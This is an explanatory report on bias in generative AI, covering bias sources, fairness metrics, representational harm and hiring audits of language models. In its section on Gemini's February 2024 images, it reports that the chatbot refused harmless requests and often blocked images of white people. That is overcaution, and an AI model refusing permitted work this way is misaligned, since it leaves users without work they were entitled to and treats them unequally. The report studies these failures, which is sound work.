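# Bias in generative AI: risks to fairness, trust and social stability in high-stakes uses

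## How biased output from a generative model reaches a decision

Generative AI models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. Bias in such a model means a systematic difference in how its output treats or portrays social groups or viewpoints. Such a difference is not always unfair. For example, there is good reason for a model to bring up pregnancy more often in answers to women's medical questions. Whether a difference wrongs anyone depends largely on what people do with the output.

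A use is high-stakes when the output can affect someone's job, schooling, health, benefits, liberty or reputation. Sorting job applications qualifies and drafting a birthday poem does not, though the same model may do both. (The European Union's AI Act has its own legal list of "high-risk" uses, which overlaps with this everyday sense.)

### Predictive and generative systems

Research on unfair AI developed around predictive systems. A bank feeds an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a model, the model estimates the chance of default, and the bank lends to applicants whose estimate is below a cut-off. The model has one task and produces one number, so it is clear what a complaint is about. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of married couples who compared their Apple credit cards and found that each wife had a much lower limit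 than her husband. The issuer, Goldman Sachs, denied using gender at all, but the output in dispute was clearly the credit limit.

A generative model has no single task. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) explains that such a model captures the structure of human-made material well enough to produce new samples that resemble it. For a language model, the first and longest stage of training, pre-training, consists of predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable next time. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, including a loan assessment, even though it was not built to assess loans.

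Post-training then turns this model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers give the model example answers to imitate. They also ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons.

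### Where bias enters

The training text is the earliest source of bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes across more than 780 saved stages of small open models. Their tests use pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and record which sentence the model rates as more probable. In a model with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills, and then levelled off. The preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger when its words appeared together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, but it was absent before training and appeared as the model learned to predict text, so the model probably learned the stereotypes from that text.

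Removing a source of training data can have mixed effects on bias. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit posts, leaving the posts out moved the gender score closer to balance on both of their tests, but moved the race score in opposite directions on the two. Chance also affected the results. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the overall score on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19.

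Human ratings are a second source of bias, and bias from pretraining can remain after a model is trained on them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the gap surprisingly durable.

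Ratings also correct some stereotypes but not others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models favour the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion and the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. The two tendencies cancel out when averaged, giving the model a bias score near zero. Across 24 models, those ranked higher on the standard quality benchmark tended to show less racial stereotyping but not less gender stereotyping.

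Yahia and colleagues found that post-training caused only small shifts and conclude that developers have to intervene during pre-training, which looks too strong as a general rule. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. At the extremes, the model's answers matched one party's almost entirely. With mixed data, a majority opinion in the data became a larger majority in the model's answers to the questions that the training covered. This effect shrank when the model reasoned before answering. A second round of imitation training on balanced data restored balance to a lopsided model, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers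 left it close to where it had started. Yahia and colleagues measured sentence probabilities, while Liu, Xu and colleagues measured survey answers. The likeliest reading of the two results is that post-training changes what its data address and leaves the rest roughly unchanged.

Bias can also enter after training, through the instruction and the setting. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave one older, small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women in various occupations. Stereotyped keywords exceeded a 5% alarm threshold for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a memo from a personnel department. An auditor who used only one of these tasks could have flagged or cleared the model, depending on the task, and either result would have been correct for that task. Vladimirova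 and colleagues add that audits should count refusals, which many discard as missing data, because safety filters can refuse the same request more often for some groups than for others.

Solaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, recommend looking for bias throughout the whole process, from the framing of the project to its deployment. Even compressing a finished model can amplify a bias. Outsiders seldom see enough of the process to tell which stage is at fault. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of soldiers and politicians from periods when nearly all of them were white men. This was an overcorrection, an attempt to remove one bias that produces an error in the opposite direction. Anthis and colleagues note that critics could not find out how the system had generated the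 images.

### Four routes from output to consequence

Output has consequences once somebody acts on it or takes it in. That can happen in four ways:

- The output is itself a judgement of a person: a model ranks 300 job applicants and the recruiter reads the top 20.
- The output is a document by which somebody else judges: a model condenses a family's case file to one page, and a caseworker decides from the page.
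- The output is advice to the person affected: a school-leaver asks a chatbot which careers would suit her.
- The output portrays a group to an audience: a news site illustrates an article about crime with generated faces.

Biased rankings, case summaries and advice can cause allocative harm, the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources. Portrayals of a group can cause representational harm, which comes from how the group is depicted.

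A ranking is the output most like that of the old predictive system, and a skew in it shows up in the list of who advanced. Bias in documents is harder to check. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the length, tone, hedging and vocabulary complexity of the reasons that models write for their decisions, and cites several studies in which the wording varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. Two candidates might both receive the recommendation "invite", one with a warm paragraph and the other with a paragraph hedged with "may" and "appears to". Human review, in which a person sees the model's output and makes the final decision, does not automatically catch this. A reviewer can judge a case summary fairly and still be wrong about the family, because the reviewer cannot weigh what the summary left out.

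Of the ways biased output can reach a decision, advice leaves the least evidence. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that suggests different careers to men and women with nearly identical profiles. A woman who follows such advice never applies for the job she might have had, so there is no rejection by an employer to appear in any statistics. Biased portrayals have an even more diffuse effect. Klenk argues that people tend to experience generated output as if someone had meant it, and that this may make a biased portrayal more credible. The argument is philosophical, and its strength depends on what experiments with audiences show.

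These routes can also combine, in which case checking each part separately is not enough. Anthis and colleagues stress that two models that are each guaranteed to be fair may be unfair when used together. Suppose one model shortens every CV to the same length, and another gives equal scores to equal texts. Each seems even-handed, but if the first tends to drop the line that explains a career break, the CVs of parents who took leave reach the second with an unexplained gap and rank lower.

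### Two meanings of fairness

One meaning of fairness is equal treatment. Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same result. A paired audit tests this by submitting both versions and comparing the results.

Fairness through unawareness tries to secure equal treatment by deleting the group label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it ineffective even for predictive systems, because other features reveal the label. It works even less well with free text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a woman named Alice, who finds a journey through South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" leaves the sentence incomplete, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Language models can also guess an author's age, location and gender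 from ordinary posts. Some tasks also need group information; for example, the answer to a doctor's question may depend on the patient's sex.

The other meaning is equality of rates, which compares whole groups. A is a person's group (0 or 1), Y is whether the person is actually qualified (1 if so), and Ŷ is the system's decision (1 if it advances the person). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that a member of group 0 advances. Of the three standard definitions, Hardt and colleagues proposed the second and third to replace the first.

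- Demographic parity, equal rates of advancement: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equal opportunity, equal rates among the qualified: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)
- Equalized odds, equal rates among the qualified and also among the unqualified: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Some invented numbers show how these come apart. A blue group and a green group each send in 100 applications. Fifty of the blue applicants are qualified and twenty of the green. Three different screening systems process the pile:

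| System | Group | Qualified who advance | Unqualified who advance | All who advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30% |
| 1 | Green | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 30% |
| 2 | Blue | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45% |
| 2 | Green | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24% |
| 3 | Blue | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45% |
| 3 | Green | 16 of 20 (80%) | 29 of 80 (36%) | 45% |

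System 1 satisfies demographic parity but fails the other two tests, because it accepts half of qualified blue applicants and nine in ten qualified green ones. System 2 satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails parity. System 3 satisfies parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because it reaches its matching totals by accepting 29 unqualified green applicants. Hardt and colleagues similarly object that parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will, just because the developers had little data on one group.

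No useful system could pass all three tests on this pile. A group's overall advancement rate equals its share of qualified people times the rate at which they advance, plus its share of unqualified people times the rate at which they advance. If the rates for qualified and unqualified people are each the same in the blue and green groups, as in System 2, the gap in overall rates is (0.80 − 0.10) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.21, which is the difference between 45% and 24%. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the system advances unqualified people as often as qualified people.

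The choice between the measures therefore needs an argument. Hardt and colleagues argue for equalized odds on the grounds that it always allows a perfectly accurate system, whereas parity forbids one whenever the groups differ in Y. One objection is that Y is itself a record somebody made. If "qualified" means "earned good reviews from past managers" and those managers unfairly marked green employees down, a system can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still reproduce their bias. Much of the dispute is about how far to trust that record.

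### Why the measures fit rankings better than free text

All three formulas require a countable decision, and two of them also require a correct answer to compare it with. A ranking provides a decision once the recruiter selects, say, the top twenty names. A score can also be used in place of a decision. For example, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) applies demographic parity to reward models by checking whether their average scores are about equal across groups.

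Xu and colleagues observe that group fairness measures assume numerical output, so they do not suit long text such as a case summary or career advice. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between its answers for Jack and Jackie may be noise. Xu and colleagues therefore collect many answers for male names and many for female names, split each answer into separate claims, and check whether other answers support each claim. If answers resemble each other significantly less across the two groups than within them, they treat this as bias. The method can detect that the advice differs between the groups, but not which group received worse advice.

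The link between generated text and anyone's gain or loss is unclear, unlike in a loan decision, where approval is plainly the benefit. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) emphasises this problem and proposes that evaluators settle three things before measuring anything: what counts as the benefit or harm (b), which traits should make no difference to it (s), and which may justify a difference (d). A system is then fair if people with the same d face the same distribution of b whatever their s. This rule becomes equalized odds if b is the decision Ŷ, s is the group A and d is the truth Y, and it becomes demographic parity if everyone is instead treated as equally deserving. For a summary of a benefits claim, b might be the chance that the caseworker approves the claim, which evaluators can measure only by giving the summaries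 to caseworkers and seeing what they decide.

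## What representational harm is

A benefits claim ends in approval or refusal, so it is at least clear what a claimant could lose because of a biased summary. A portrayal usually has no such definite outcome. If a chatbot keeps giving the struggling pupil in its stories a Latin American name, no reader loses a job or a loan as a result, and researchers who agree that something is wrong still disagree about what the harm is.

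### Origins of the distinction

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in *The Problem with Bias*, a 2017 conference paper. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction in a keynote to machine-learning researchers the same year. As Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported, Crawford defined representational harm as what happens when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone withholds a resource. One example in the talk involved both harms. Latanya Sweeney had found that Google searches for typically Black names brought up adverts for criminal background checks. The adverts link Black people with crime, and may lead an employer who looks up an applicant to reject them.

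According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford also argued that representational bias lies at the root of every allocative harm. That claim is probably too strong. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) repeats a counterexample from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, in which a company relocates production to raise its profits and workers lose their jobs, though no one thought less of them. Software can also harm a group without anyone thinking less of its members, when developers have too little data on them.

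In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) wrote that a system does representational harm when it shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Later researchers adopted this definition. Blodgett and colleagues also read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty named allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one paper in six paired an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, with a more distant allocative one, and many of these used the distant harm to justify the research without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as harmful in its own right. Researchers who do this no longer rely on a harm they haven't measured, but they still need a better justification for their work.

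### Stereotyping, demeaning, omission and erasure

Four kinds of representational harm come up repeatedly:

- Stereotyping applies a generalisation about a group to its members. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, quote a story by Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in which a star pupil, John, tutors a classmate in Spanish. The classmate, Maria, has recently moved from Mexico and is a native speaker.
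- Demeaning output presents a group as inferior or unworthy of respect. Google Photos once labelled Black people as gorillas.
- Omission leaves a group out. Fewer than 3% of the love stories that Shieh and colleagues collected featured a couple other than a man and a woman.
- Erasure gives a group the features of another, usually dominant, group, so that whatever is distinctive about it disappears. An image-tagging system whose only gender labels are "man" and "woman" does this to non-binary people.

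The boundaries of representational harm are loose. A stereotype can count even if it isn't unkind. In a story by Google's PaLM 2, a new employee from India named Priya is grateful for her American mentor's help. Shieh and colleagues read this as the stereotype of the compliant Asian woman, because Priya always receives help and never leads. Researchers also disagree about whether to include systems that work less well for some people, such as speech recognition that mishears speakers of less common languages. Blodgett and colleagues counted this as representational harm, while Shelby and colleagues (2022), whose classification draws on 172 papers, put quality of service in a separate category.

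### Where the harm lies

The approach closest to older research on lending and hiring is to count how often each group receives a given label. Engelmann and Susser cite an analysis of image search in which women tended to come up as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". None of these labels is objectionable on its own, so the harm must lie in their unequal distribution. In effect, this approach applies demographic parity to labels instead of loans. It makes the harm measurable, but only once somebody has decided which labels are desirable and what distribution to compare them with.

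Counting how often a label is applied to each group is a poor way to measure the harm of labeling Black people as gorillas. The label would have been wrong even if it had appeared only once. Applying it equally often to white people would not have fixed the problem, because the insult depends on a history of describing Black people as less than human. A rival approach therefore looks for harm in single outputs and checks each one against a list of types, such as stereotyping and demeaning. Clear cases are easy to classify this way, but the rest depend on what a word or image means to a particular audience, which people dispute.

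Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that nearly all existing definitions point to observable behaviour and leave out the mind of the person affected. They would extend the term to changes in beliefs, attention and feelings that may harm someone. In their simplest example, an algorithm rates a borrower as a credit risk but still suitable for a loan. The borrower gets the money but may think less of themselves. In a longer example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and it names only men. Chien and Danks ask whether a girl reading the list would be less inclined to pursue the sport, or would feel more stress about succeeding at it. They did not run an experiment to answer these questions.

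This view is attractive because psychologists already have questionnaires for social anxiety, regret over decisions and the like. But Chien and Danks concede that no company can survey its users after every chat, so evaluators would often still have to infer the mental change from behaviour. The view also makes the harm depend on who sees the content. If the target of a racist caricature shrugs it off and nobody else sees it, the caricature has caused no harmful mental change, yet it still seems to wrong its target.

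Engelmann and Susser locate the harm in social standing. They draw on Fraser's idea of parity of participation, that social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. This requires that people have enough material resources and that the society's institutions not embody values that rank some kinds of people below others. Fraser's example of someone with money but not equal standing is a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. On this view, a portrayal wrongs people if it helps to keep their standing low. Engelmann and Susser call this misrecognition, and it can happen whether the portrayal is accurate or false.

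Fraser's standard also gives grounds for rejecting some complaints. White supremacists may feel diminished by living alongside people they look down on, but they have no claim to a remedy, because any remedy would subordinate others. The standard does not give evaluators a test they could run. Fraser denied that any metric could settle whether parity exists, and thought that people have to argue it out in public. There is also a gap in the evidence for applying the standard to chatbots. Fraser's clearest cases are institutions, such as marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples, and a chatbot's story is not an institution. Whether millions of such stories add up to something comparable depends on how portrayals affect audiences, which experiments would have to test.

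### An accurate picture of an unequal profession

In 2013 the scholar Safiya Noble noted that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. Engelmann and Susser say these results were more or less accurate for the United States at the time. Someone counting the images would find no harm if they compared them with the workforce, but a great deal if they compared them with an equal split. No single photograph was demeaning. Engelmann and Susser think there is a case for showing a higher share of women among doctors than the workforce had, because the accurate results arguably helped to keep women in lower-status work. They grant that there are reasonable arguments against this, and that such a policy might make the system somewhat less reliable and less trusted.

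It is less clear what accuracy means for generated images. Suppose 70% of a country's surgeons are men and 100 users each ask for one picture of a surgeon. A model that always draws a surgeon of the more common gender produces 100 pictures of men. One that matches the workforce produces 70, and one that aims for parity produces 50. But each user sees only one picture, and a picture of a woman operating is not false, since some surgeons are women. So there is more room for diversity in generated images than the word "inaccurate" implies, at least when the user asks for an illustration.

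If a user asks a factual question, such as what share of surgeons are women, the only correct answer is the real figure, even if it is discouraging. Chien and Danks give a similar example from lending. A system that associates less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy correctly, and removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans for people without the support they need.

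Users should decide most requests through their own wording. Where the request leaves the matter open, someone has to choose a default, and at present that is the developer. Google had already faced this choice with image search, when it rebalanced its results for "CEO" after criticism that they showed almost only men. Crawford responded by asking, "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" Engelmann and Susser want the public to decide collectively, but they do not describe a procedure for doing so.

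### A group that disagrees about itself

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how Jewish families spend the Sabbath. An Orthodox family will not switch on a light, a liberal one may drive to synagogue, and a secular one may treat it like any other Saturday. An answer that described only one of these would be accurate about some Jews but leave out the rest.

Older evidence suggests that models portrayed minority groups in particular with too little variety. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) compared texts that ChatGPT wrote about different groups of Americans. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans. Texts about women were also slightly more alike than texts about men.

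Engelmann and Susser explain why the natural remedy, asking the group itself, can fail. Developers usually combine people's ratings into one score. If 60 of 100 Jewish raters prefer the Orthodox description and 40 prefer the liberal one, the reward model will tend to score the Orthodox description higher, and a chatbot trained on that score may give it far more than 60% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues saw majorities grow in this way when they trained models on survey answers. Developers also choose which members to invite, what they may discuss and whether their views change anything.

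Fraser would not give a group the final say on its own portrayal in any case. If a religious minority sought recognition for practices that lowered the standing of its women, Fraser would reject the claim. This protects dissenters within the group, but it means that someone has to judge the group's customs, and it is hard to see what entitles a software company to do so. A text model can often avoid this problem by describing the disagreement, as the best answer to the teacher does, but an image generator cannot do that when it draws one family at one table.

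### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google withdrew the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after introducing it. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes the best-known case, in which a request for a German soldier of 1943 produced what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniform. Gemini also showed America's Founding Fathers as Black and the Pope as a woman, according to NPR (2024), and often blocked requests for images of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-white bias. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias".

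Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* describes two separate faults. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the system to show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests.

The false historical pictures show that a diverse set of faces for every request is the wrong target, because the soldiers of 1943 would meet it. Fraser's standard gives a different reason to object to the pictures. A racially mixed group of Founding Fathers hides the fact that the real ones kept Black people out of power, which does not help the people Google's adjustment was supposed to include.

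It is harder to explain what was wrong with the refusals in terms of standing. White Americans did not lose their standing as equals because a chatbot declined to draw them for three weeks, and a strict follower of Fraser might conclude that nobody suffered misrecognition. But a user who can get a picture of a Black couple and not of a white one is being treated unequally, and most people would call that unfair without needing a theory of status. The standard for generated images therefore has to include equal treatment as well as misrecognition.

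In most of these cases the correct output is clear. A German soldier of 1943 should almost always be a white man, a request for a white couple should produce one, and a request for "a soldier", with no country or date, can reasonably produce all sorts of people. Before it paused the feature, Google defended showing a wide range of people as "generally a good thing", in a statement quoted in Quartz's *Google AI Gemini's 'problematic' responses are 'completely unacceptable,' CEO says*. The correct output for "a pope" is less clear, since the user might be illustrating a history lesson or a novel. The pollster Nate Silver saw the episode as a warning against leaving so much power to a handful of engineers. That complaint would have been much weaker if Google had published its default and let the user's words override it.

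### Measuring portrayals

Shieh and colleagues ran the largest of the early studies of generated stories. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 short stories from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. All five are now several generations old, so the results are historical. The researchers wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships in the United States, none of which mentioned race, gender or sexuality, and ran each prompt 1,000 times on each model. Half of the prompts involved no difference in power between characters, such as one about a student who excels in science. The other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

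To estimate race they used first names. Voter records from Florida, in which 27 million people state their race, give the probability that someone called Maria or John belongs to each group, and Wikipedia data filled in two groups that the records lack. They then calculated two ratios:

- Representation ratio: a group's share of the characters in the stories without a power difference, divided by its share of the US population.
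- Subordination ratio: a group's share of the subordinate characters, divided by its share of the dominant ones.

A value of 1 means proportionate representation in the first case and no link with power in the second. White characters made up between 71% and 84% of the characters in the neutral stories, depending on the model and the topic. The median representation ratios for minority groups ran from 0.22 to 0.66. Minority characters became much more common once a story needed someone to help. These are the counts for some of the names in the school stories, for all five models together:

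| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in almost a fifth of the roughly 75,000 stories of this type. Amari, a typically Black name, was an exception, and all of its appearances as a star student came from PaLM 2.

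The direction of the skew is not in serious doubt, but the most extreme figures call for caution. Shieh and colleagues report that some groups were over a thousand times more likely to appear in the subordinate role. Ratios that large come from very small denominators. Claude, for example, made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. A handful more star students would have cut the ratio severalfold without changing the overall pattern much.

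The choice of baseline also matters. Shieh and colleagues compared the characters in the models' stories with the census, which shows how far the models departed from the population but not whether human authors would have done better. *Marked Personas* (2023) compared models with people given the same prompts and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes in their descriptions.

Neither comparison measures the effect on readers. Shieh and colleagues argue that such stories can cause stereotype threat, in which people perform worse after a reminder of a stereotype about their group. They base this on earlier psychological experiments with lists of words, and did not test anyone who had read the stories. This omission is typical of the field. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems, including 367 of fairness, in *Measuring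 What Matters*. Nearly nine in ten of the fairness measures examined the model or its output. Across all 791 measures, the reviewers found little guidance on how a score relates to the harm people experience or how high it must be before a developer should act.

Even the tools that exist often go unused. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. All had run into problems that kept them from using public data sets and tests. One found that many samples in a data set meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for the workplace, but the available ones covered casual chat. Half were uneasy about public tests because the answers may have been in a model's training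 data. A participant who did obtain a score still wondered, "when will this number become problematic?"

Harvey and colleagues trace many of these problems to tools whose designers never defined what they were measuring. A tool that looks for negative stereotypes may perform poorly on flattering ones, and so could fail to flag the story of grateful Priya. They advise designers to write down a definition first and then check the tool against it. This would help with validity, but some of the obstacles came from employers. Participants had little time to search for tools, ran into rules on data security and licensing, and saw few rewards for measuring this kind of harm. Some gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix.

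The interviews, held between June and August 2024, do not establish how common these difficulties are. Harvey and colleagues sent 73 unsolicited emails to possible participants, which led to only one interview, and they suspect that people with complaints were more willing to talk. All the interviews were in English, so problems in other languages are probably underrepresented. One participant, who speaks a less widely used European language, had considered building a tool for that language but dropped the idea because so few people were likely to adopt it.

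## Hiring: do language models treat applicants unequally?

Bias in hiring is easier to measure than bias in portrayal, because an applicant either advances or does not. Researchers also have an established method for detecting unequal treatment, the paired audit, which compares applications that differ only in a group signal such as a name. Economists used it to study employers long before researchers applied it to chatbots.

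### From employers to models

In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some carried names common among White Americans, such as Emily, and others names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. The callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of advancing to the next stage, was about 3.2 percentage points.

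Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. Later papers quote two different results from it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a gap of 1.6 points, which adjusts for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.1 points, the overall effect of a distinctively Black name.

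Keita and colleagues point out that a name can also suggest an applicant's education, income or citizenship. For both employers and models, a callback gap therefore shows that the name affected the decision, but not exactly which association was responsible.

### Fourteen models and a change of name

Gao and colleagues followed the 2022 design closely. They took 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each of 14 models played a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it and took each model's most probable answer.

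The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, is now of historical interest. In 953 pairs it advanced only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 pairs only the applicant with the Black name. The other 22,628 pairs received matching answers and cancel out, so the gap is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division, where b and c are the two counts:

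χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so it almost certainly does not explain a value of 185.6. The four pairs for each vacancy are not fully independent, but the result held when Gao and colleagues counted each vacancy as a single observation.

None of the 13 later models, released between March 2024 and April 2026, significantly favoured White names. In the table, a positive race gap means the model favoured White names, and a positive gender gap means it favoured men.

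| Model | Share of applicants advanced | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
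| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
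| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black names, by about 0.4 points, but those results are no longer significant when the threshold is adjusted for 14 tests. The other four had no detectable race gap. The gender test used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and two showed no gap. Most gaps favouring women were below one point, but Claude 3 Haiku's was by far the largest, at 5.80 points.

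Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then, as the techniques matured, back towards it. The data support this only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, shows no gap on race or gender, but GLM-5.1, from the following month, favours Black names by 1.6 points. The suggested trend also starts from a single 2023 model, and others of about that age behaved differently. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports older experiments in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models, taken together, were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. A model's release date is therefore a poor predictor of the direction of its bias.

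An average callback gap of zero can also hide a lot of unequal treatment. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4% of the total), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini counts as unbiased because its differences ran about equally in both directions. Some of them may be random, since these systems can vary a little even when set to give their most probable answer. But if the rest are real, many applicants won or lost an interview because of a name.

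GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the same procedure generated both sets of profiles. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on that model's figures.

### How large a two-point gap is

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues use for human employers and about the same as the 2.1 points that Keita and colleagues quote. Percentage points alone do not show how serious a gap is.

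American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a protected group's selection rate as initial evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the majority group's (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*). The employer then has to show that the selection criterion is related to the job.

The human employers of 2004 would have failed the test, because White names drew 50% more callbacks, which means Black names drew about 67% as many as White names. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced roughly 90% of Black-named applicants and 92% of White-named applicants, a ratio of 98%. Every race gap in the table passes, including Llama-3.1-8B's, with a ratio of about 93%. The only failure is Claude 3 Haiku on gender, because it advanced men at about 79% of the rate for women.

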